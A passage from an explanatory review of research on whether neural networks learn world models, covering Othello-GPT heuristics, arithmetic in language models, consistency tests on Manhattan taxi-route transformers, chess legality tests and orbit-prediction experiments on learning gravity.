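A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the edits matter more than the probes' accuracy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns both concerns into a definition. Under this definition, a network uses a world model if its computation passes through an internal representation that corresponds to a simplified state of the world, and its output can be calculated from that representation. The definition also excludes models that follow trivially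 from the data or the task. In Othello, for example, whether a square is occupied follows directly from whether it appears in the list of moves, so finding that information in a network would prove little, and the colour of a disc is a better test.

### The rules that Othello-GPT uses

The probes and edits don't explain how the network computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, 2024) reported that the network appears to combine many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board.

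One rule concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a single neuron in the network's second layer pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a reasonable guess, because an opponent who plays A4 often captures discs along that line. The researchers found the rule by measuring how much each neuron moves activity along the linear probe's directions, then tracing what switches this neuron on. Parts of the first layer detect whether B4 came earlier in the list of moves. If it did not, another neuron suppresses the second-layer neuron.

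The rule is sometimes wrong, since the move to A4 may have captured discs along a different line. Later layers usually correct the error. The neuron detects this arrangement only on those squares. Other neurons recognise patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not.

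In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In one late layer, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers replaced well-described neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. On squares away from the centre, the probability of moves that pattern made legal fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% for moves made legal by a different pattern. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the rules work alongside other mechanisms, some spread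 over many neurons.

### How language models do arithmetic

Othello-GPT learned from one small game, so it may not be typical. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for heuristics in four general language models, mainly Llama3-8B. The models had to complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers first ran the model on one sum, such as "21 + 17 =", saved the activity of one component, and inserted it while the model was working on another, "226 − 68 =". If the answer shifted towards 38, the component mattered. After narrowing the search to single neurons, they found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

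Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity for many pairs of numbers, and calculated which answers its output made more likely. One neuron was highly active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of those numbers. For 226 − 68, this neuron alone leaves about thirty candidates. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and each favours a different set of answers. The correct answer, 158, gets the most support overall. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

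Researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to such rules. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few rules. On the sums it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, which is not a way that a written subtraction method would fail.

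There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose the rule categories themselves, so they may have missed a more general pattern. The models also treated each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so they could not work digit by digit, as people do on paper.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They found that it relies on features (patterns of activity that each stand for one thing) that work like entries in a look-up table. One feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It is always right about the last digit, and it applies to both 36 + 59 and 116 + 289, so it is more general than a memorised sum. But it gives no information about the size of the answer, which has to come from elsewhere in the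 network.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more unified account, based on three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spring. Distance along the helix reflects a number's size, and position around it repeats at regular intervals. If a full turn takes ten steps, then 6 steps plus 9 steps make one full turn and 5 more steps, which gives the last digit of the sum. The same rotation works for every pair of digits, whereas the look-up feature covers only one pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, and they were able to describe even the activity of single neurons in these terms. A neuron that seems to hold an isolated rule may therefore be part of a general method.

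These possibilities are hard to tell apart. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes models' comparisons of measurements to useful but incomplete cues. For example, a larger unit often means a larger quantity, but 1 km is less than 2,000 m. The paper states that such an explanation does not uniquely identify the computation inside the model.

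### Whether combined heuristics amount to a world model

In Othello-GPT, the heuristics and the world model are different parts of the same process. The heuristics are small rules that the network uses to work out the board, and the edits show that its predictions then depend on that board. Many of the rules are unreliable, but they correct one another before the network makes its prediction, so the board can still be nearly accurate.

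One reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questions the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. A normal program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks. If a machine ran them all at once, an observer without the source code might see only a mass of unrelated rules.

Another comment explains why applying many rough rules in parallel may be close to the best design available to a transformer. The obvious method, updating the board after every move, can take 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and the early layers at the next move cannot access it.

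The essay *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* extends this defence to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. The essay acknowledges that some versions of the idea are unfalsifiable, since a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour. The evidence may also be biased, because simple rules are easiest for researchers to find.

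A useful test therefore needs a stricter definition. The first commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. The 1,036 patterns in Othello pass, because they all follow from one sentence about trapping discs in a line. By this test, a network whose rules are copies of one template, adapted to each part of the board, is applying the game's own rule in parallel, while a network whose rules each have their own exceptions has only a patchwork.

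To test whether a network has learned a general rule of capture or a separate rule for each place, researchers could remove from the training data every game in which a move to A4 captures discs along the line through B4, C4 and D4, but keep similar captures everywhere else. Only a network with the general rule should handle the missing case. The test without the C5 opening could not show this, because the training data still included captures from C5 later in other games.

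A debate in the comments on *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* shows that such a test can leave room for disagreement. It concerned GPT-4's attempts to decode messages encoded by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Memorised rules should work best on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the internet, while a step-by-step method should work best on a shift of 1, which is the simplest. GPT-4 did unusually well on both, which one commenter took as evidence that it used both heuristics and a real algorithm. The essay's author replied that a heuristic for moving a letter one place, which the model could repeat only a few times, would give the same result.

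Researchers can also test for a patchwork through a model's behaviour, by checking whether it makes the same predictions after different histories that lead to the same board, or whether it treats those histories alike when it learns a new task. Inconsistent answers do not prove that the model is a patchwork, however. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that has an accurate map and uses it, but still behaves as if the map were incoherent. The network places states that allow the same next actions close together in its latent space, so it can confuse them, though this does little harm to its next prediction.

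## Accurate predictions from inconsistent maps

A network with an accurate model of the lift makes the same predictions after any two journeys that end on the same floor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues built two tests on this principle in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The tests use only a network's predictions, not its internal activity. Networks that scored very well on older measures did badly on them.

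### Telling two states apart

The tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can describe. A DFA has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ (such as moves), a starting state q₀, a set of accepted states F, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. In Vafa and colleagues' version, F contains every state except one "reject" state. Any illegal move leads to the reject state, and no later move leads out of it.

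The lift fits this description if pressing "up" on floor 5 or "down" on floor 1 becomes illegal instead of having no effect. Floors 2, 3 and 4 then allow the same next presses, so telling them apart requires looking two presses ahead. For example, "down, down" is legal from floor 3 but not from floor 2. In a building with 101 floors, floors 50 and 51 allow the same sequences of up to 49 presses, so telling them apart requires a sequence of 50.

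The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that any two different states of a DFA with no redundant states have a separating sequence. This is a continuation, possibly a long one, that is legal from one state and illegal from the other.

This exposes a weakness in the usual next-move test, which counts how often a network's top prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole DFA if, after every possible history, it gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one. But a model that very nearly meets this standard may still be far from recovering the right DFA.

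Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. The state is the number of discs in each column. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, no column is full and every move is legal. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 therefore passes the next-move test in more than 99% of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

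### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues' first test, sequence compression, measures whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Their second, sequence distinction, measures whether it treats two histories differently when they lead to different states.

Both tests need a rule for which continuations a model accepts, because a trained network gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. To test compression, they pick a state and two histories that reach it. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history, then check whether the model also accepts all 30 after the second. If it rejects any of them, the pair fails. Compression precision is the average result over many states.

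For distinction, they pick two different states and compare the continuations that really separate them with those that the model treats as separating them:

recall = true separating continuations that the model also separates ÷ all true separating continuations

precision = continuations the model separates that are truly separating ÷ all continuations the model separates

Neither test is enough alone. The 1/7 model makes the same predictions after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. Tests of logical consistency in language models have a similar problem. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) compared four models and found that the one that contradicted itself least avoided contradictions mainly by declining to commit to an answer.

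### Taxi rides in Manhattan

To apply the tests to something like a real map, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route began with its origin and destination, then gave a move for each street, such as "north" or "south-east", and finished with an end token. The transformers never received the map itself. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

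There were three sets of training routes. The first contained the shortest path for each of 2.9 million real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers added artificial traffic delays to the streets before finding the quickest way. The third contained 91 million random walks, generated by picking a legal street at random at each intersection.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Position read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
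|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. On journeys between new pairs of intersections, 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest. Yet in nine cases out of ten, it accepted different continuations after two histories that led to the same intersection with the same destination, which is evidence against its having learned the map. *World Modeling in Transformers* repeated the compression test in 2026 and got almost the same scores: 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52.

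The compression test is strict, which matters most for the random-walk network. If the 30 continuations failed independently, a failure rate of just over 2% would lower the score to 0.50. The random-walk network scored 100% when the researchers looked only one move ahead. Its results also depended on the threshold, ε. In a smaller set of runs with ε at 0.0001, its compression precision rose to 0.79 and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At 0.000001, compression precision reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted nearly everything. No threshold gave a perfect result on both tests, but the random-walk network came much closer than its score of 0.50 suggests. The shortest-path network did badly on distinction at every threshold.

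### Drawing the map that the routes imply

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each network's routes implied. They used the networks to generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then gave the routes to an algorithm that started with the real intersections and no streets. As long as a route was legal, the algorithm added the real streets it used. When a route included an impossible move, the algorithm added a false street in that direction, choosing the one that let the route continue legally for longest. The algorithm could not add a street longer than half a mile, give an intersection two streets in the same direction, or give it more than a set number of streets.

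These rules favour the network, but the maps were still jumbled. In the random-walk network's map, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers above the streets around them.

Occasional random slips by a network with a perfect map cannot explain the tangle. The researchers tested this by changing a random move in some correct routes, so that the routes contained errors at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. The test does not rule out systematic errors in using a good map, though. For example, a driver with a perfect map who is mistaken about where he is will make a series of turns that are right for another part of town, and random changes would not reproduce such errors.

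### Detours

An inconsistent map would matter less if the routes were always good. Vafa and colleagues tested this by adding detours. As the network produced a route, each move had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal one. They always left the network a way to reach the destination in time. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
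|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop in valid routes from 99% to 69% is more serious than it looks. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of similar routes would contain one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid, whereas a person who knew the area could find another way.

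The random-walk network performed far better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when, 75% of the time, its move was replaced with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. When 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, the tournament version completed 5% of games legally, while the random-game version completed 97%.

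A non-linear probe could recover most of the board from the tournament version, so a network's predictions can be inconsistent even when a probe can read the board. The low distinction scores need careful interpretation, because the tests compare legal moves while a network trained on expert games predicts moves that experts would play. It may give a legal but terrible move a probability below the threshold, and the test would then count this as a prediction that the move is illegal. This explains the compression score less well, since a terrible move is equally terrible after either of two openings that lead to the same board.

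The third setting was a logic puzzle for general language models about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans still possible. For example, "A is in seat 1" leaves two plans. Adding "B is next to C" rules out neither, so the state stays the same, and a model should accept the same further statements whether or not it was added. The models could reason in writing before answering.

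GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The highest compression precision among the eight models was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no model's distinction recall reached 0.60. The paper's text says no model exceeded 40% on compression, which its results contradict. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about today's reasoning models, which developers have trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length.

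Researchers have since used other methods to test how well newer models keep track of a world. *HalluWorld* (2026) sends a navigator, GPT-5.4-mini, through a grid and asks other models about the grid's state as it moves. Following the journey did not always make the models' answers more accurate. This appeared to depend on how hard the task was and how well each model could reason. The test checks answers against the true state but does not compare different histories that lead to the same state.

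### A poor map or a lost driver

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, and a probe could read its position 99% of the time, but its implied map was inconsistent. *World Modeling in Transformers* describes the same network as having an accurate map and traces its errors to losing track of its position.

The researchers first averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get a direction for each in latent space. From these directions they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then tested whether the network uses this information. They chose pairs of intersections that are both one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted its direction from the network's activity and added the other's. The network then made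 the correct move for the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

The evidence for the streets is good but less complete. The researchers placed the direction representing an intersection in the network's activity, gave the network a move, and looked at which intersection's activity increased most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of nearly 9,000 streets and in the top five for 93%.

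A separate part of the network's activity encodes the direction of the destination. With this part removed, over 99% of the network's moves were still legal, but it reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%. Legal moves and sensible routes therefore depend on different mechanisms, so a single test score for both does not show which has failed.

Most of the illegal moves came late in long journeys. The random pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart, whereas the training routes typically ended 9 moves from where they began. Sometimes the taxi was still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves. Such cases made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test, but accounted for 57% of the test's illegal moves. In these cases, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signals for others interfere, so the network makes moves that suit a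 different intersection.

This also changes what the compression score means. The researchers could read the correct, shared intersection from the network in all 146 pairs of histories they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures occurred during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

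To restore the model's position, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction at one layer after every move. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of legal journeys in the mapping test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These gains support their account, but nearly a third of the pairs in the compression test still failed, which suggests that losing track of position is not the whole explanation.

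The original conclusion still holds for the two networks trained on shortest paths. The same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. The trained probes in the 2024 study did far better on these networks, so the networks do encode some information about position, but less directly. Only 24% and 12% of street connections were readable, compared with 89% for the random-walk network.

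The two studies therefore disagree about one of the three networks, and the disagreement is partly about terminology. Vafa and colleagues require a network's behaviour to match the true map, while *World Modeling in Transformers* separates the map from the ability to use it. The distinction matters for anyone trying to fix a network, because practice on long journeys should help if the network uses its map poorly, while a better map should help if the map itself is wrong. People's mental maps also contain inconsistencies, so an occasional contradiction does not show that a network falls short of human level.

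### Varied or expert training data

The taxi results suggest that a simple fix is to train networks on varied behaviour instead of the best behaviour. A car on the shortest path never makes a wrong turn, so shortest-path data contain no examples of recovering from one. Random walks reach the same intersection by many routes and leave it in every legal direction.

The random-walk network also had more routes to learn from, but the amount of training does not explain its advantage. The noisy-path network was the same size and processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network, yet it had the worst compression score. The Othello comparison is much less clear because the random-game version also had far more games to learn from.

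Results from chess complicate the case for variety. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on random or high-quality games and had each one play opponents that tried to provoke an illegal move. The most effective opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It provoked illegal moves from every network, even though those trained on the largest datasets made legal predictions more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests.

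Larger datasets reliably helped, but training on random games did not have the advantage that training on random walks had in Manhattan. With 500,000 training games each, the standard network trained on random games eventually made an illegal move in 95% of games against an opponent that moved at random, compared with 82% for the one trained on high-quality games. Against the most effective opponent, a network trained on 10 million random games failed 97% of the time, and one trained on 16 million human games failed just under 40% of the time.

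Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the second network seemed reliable because it steered play towards familiar positions. To test this, they started its games with random legal moves. It failed in 67% of games after 20 such moves and in 86% after 60. Its apparent reliability therefore depended on familiar positions, although even after these random openings it failed less often than the network trained on random games.

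Coverage may explain why the chess and Manhattan results differ. Ninety-one million random walks can visit 4,580 intersections from every side many times, but no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of chess positions. A network trained on random chess games also has to spread its predictions over all the legal moves, rather than find a few plausible ones as it would if trained on good games, so a small error can rank an illegal move first.

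The chess study also found that the board state its probes decoded from the networks had little influence on their moves, unlike in Othello-GPT. But the probes read only the last layer, and the networks may have finished using the board state before that layer.

Better training on the same data also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a smaller network on the random walks for six passes instead of one. Its compression score was 0.65. When 75% of moves were replaced at random, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95%.

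One of their other networks, trained to predict several tokens ahead, scored only 0.32 for compression but completed 87% of routes with detours. A low compression score therefore does not always mean that a network handles detours badly. Predicting several tokens at once can also blur states that should stay separate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports this trade-off on the Manhattan data and reduces it by tying the network's predictions to the internal states that the true continuation produces.

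A network trained on random walks learns to take indirect routes. On journeys of 10 to 25 moves, its routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. But *World Modeling in Transformers* found a single direction in the network's activity that controls how directly it heads for its destination. Adjusting it reduced the average to 1.26 times the shortest path, while the share of journeys that ended at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The network had learned enough from random walks to take fairly direct routes, although next-token prediction had not rewarded it for doing so.

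## From planetary orbits to the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between each planet and the Sun, and his laws also solved problems that Kepler's rules could not. A network trained on orbits might learn something like Kepler's rules or Newton's laws, and accurate predictions of orbits would not show which it had learned.

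Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the difference by retraining the network on many small new tasks and examining how it generalised from each. Three of them had worked on the taxi study, which instead judged networks on the task they had already learned.

### The inductive bias probe

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data. Each algorithm does well only on the functions its inductive bias favours. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should tend to learn functions that depend only on the state. They test for this with the inductive bias probe, which, unlike the probes in the Othello studies, does not examine the network's internal activity.

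Their simplest example, the lattice task, closely resembles the lift. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of up to five positions. Each token moves it left (L), moves it right (R) or leaves it where it is. L is illegal at the left end and R at the right end. The histories "R, R" and "R, stay, R" both lead to position 3. The test then works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next token in random legal sequences.
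2. Toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1. For example, positions 1 and 4 might get 0, and the others 1.
3. Fine-tune the network on 100 histories, each with the label of the position it leads to.
4. Record the labels that the network now predicts for other histories.
5. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

The labels are arbitrary, so the network can learn them only from examples. If it groups histories by position, a few examples of each position are enough for it to label all the other histories correctly.

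Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and m_D(x) the network's prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of histories. The two scores are:

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the share of different-state pairs that receive different predictions. Coin tosses give two positions the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would make the same prediction for half of the different-state pairs. The researchers rescale both scores so that a perfect learner scores 1 and an uninformative network scores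 0.

Neither score means much alone, as with compression and distinction in the taxi study. For example, a network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score for respecting state, even though it can't distinguish one state from another.

### Results on the lattice and Othello

Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with four other designs that read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary of it. After training, all five chose a legal next token every time on the five-position lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower.

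| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer did worst throughout, perhaps because the other models keep a running summary, which suits a state that changes one step at a time. The transformer had the highest R-IB in Othello, so the lattice result does not show a general weakness of transformers.

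Learning to predict Othello moves did not improve the transformer's scores. Its R-IB was about 0.7 with or without that training, and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, which are all that next-token prediction requires. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same moves and 0.63 on pairs with different moves. All five designs showed this gap, both in Othello and on the lattice, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same tokens.

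Fine-tuning a Mamba network to output the whole board gave a similar result. The network often got some discs wrong, but its incorrect board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

The grouping is only a tendency, since even boards with different legal moves received matching predictions too often. The earlier training still helped. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random parameters. A network can therefore contain much information about the board, as the Othello-GPT studies found, without using it consistently when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

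### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next token.

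The model's predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of this state. They then compared its predictions with those of a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

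They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity itself:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers first supplied the true forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of new solar systems:

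| Sample | Formula that best described the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

A control experiment showed that the data and the search were adequate. The researchers gave the true state at each point to a very simple method they call an oracle. The oracle predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points with known forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples.

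Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and each search used only 1,000 of its predictions. If those predictions follow no short formula, each search may find a different formula that fits poorly. The experiment is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied five other laws.

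A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because acceleration is force divided by mass, so m₁ cancels out and leaves G · m₂ / r². The network needed m₁ to predict the force but could not have learned to infer it from orbits. The researchers reduced this problem by also supplying the true force at two points in each test system. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes both masses from the calculation, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁ / exp(r).

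In a smaller test, the researchers gave three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at about ten of those times, without saying that the strengths were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and newer models have since replaced all three.

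### Seven thousand unrelated positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts random and changes during training. Neighbouring bins in the orbit data are only about two million kilometres apart, but their embeddings start no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

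The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's team had released and used a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding, with an R² of about 0.86. When they redrew a circular orbit from the probe's readings, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate coordinates to calculate distance, and distance to calculate force, so they consider this map too inaccurate to support a law of gravity. They accept that the network might store a better map non-linearly, which its very accurate predictions make plausible.

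To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on simple waves, varying the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error in the map followed this rule closely:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, extra data brought diminishing returns, while cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the map. But coarse bins limit precision. If 128 bins covered the full width of the simulated solar systems, each would be about 0.8 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

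A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs from the start. This also helped the image generators that Sethi and colleagues trained to draw circles of a given size. But Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers for orbits and found that tokens worked better.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the way errors build up. To generate an orbit, the network uses each prediction as part of the input for the next, so a small error leads to a larger one. In their tests, planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Tokens limit the problem because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions. With plain numbers, the researchers limited it by adding random noise to the past positions during training:

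L = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here f is the network, rᵢ is the planet's true position at step i, εᵢ contains a random number for each coordinate and σ sets the amount of noise. The inputs contain errors but the target does not, so the network learns to correct for mistakes like its own. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With noise added, networks using plain numbers beat those using tokens for every amount of training data. Without it, they could lose when there was plenty of data, which probably explains the earlier finding.

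### From ellipses to forces

Even after these changes, the network did not represent forces precisely. When it could use up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and direction of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the network a Keplerian model, because it seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path so far and continue the curve.

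When they then restricted the network to the two latest positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call this restricted network a Newtonian model. The change between the two settings was gradual.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law of motion is second-order. It determines acceleration, which is the rate of change of velocity, and velocity is the rate of change of position. If the force at each point is known, a planet's position and velocity determine all its later motion. A single position does not reveal the velocity, but two positions separated by a short time Δt do. The acceleration at step i is approximately:

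a(rᵢ) ≈ (rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) / Δt²

Rearranging this gives the next position:

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + Δt² · a(rᵢ)

The terms 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star.

Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where G · m₂ = 1 and with Δt = 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data. It moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.0199, 0.1987). The star's pull gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0). Multiplying this by Δt² gives (−0.04, 0), and adding the result to the straight-line position gives a predicted position of (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

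The networks with longer contexts fitted ellipses, while those with too little history to fit an ellipse used forces. The ellipses gave more accurate predictions. Small errors in two positions cause a large error in the velocity calculated from them, whereas an ellipse fitted to many positions averages most of the errors out. Because fitting ellipses was the better method for this task, improving the predictions would not have led the networks from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces.

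### What the designers supplied

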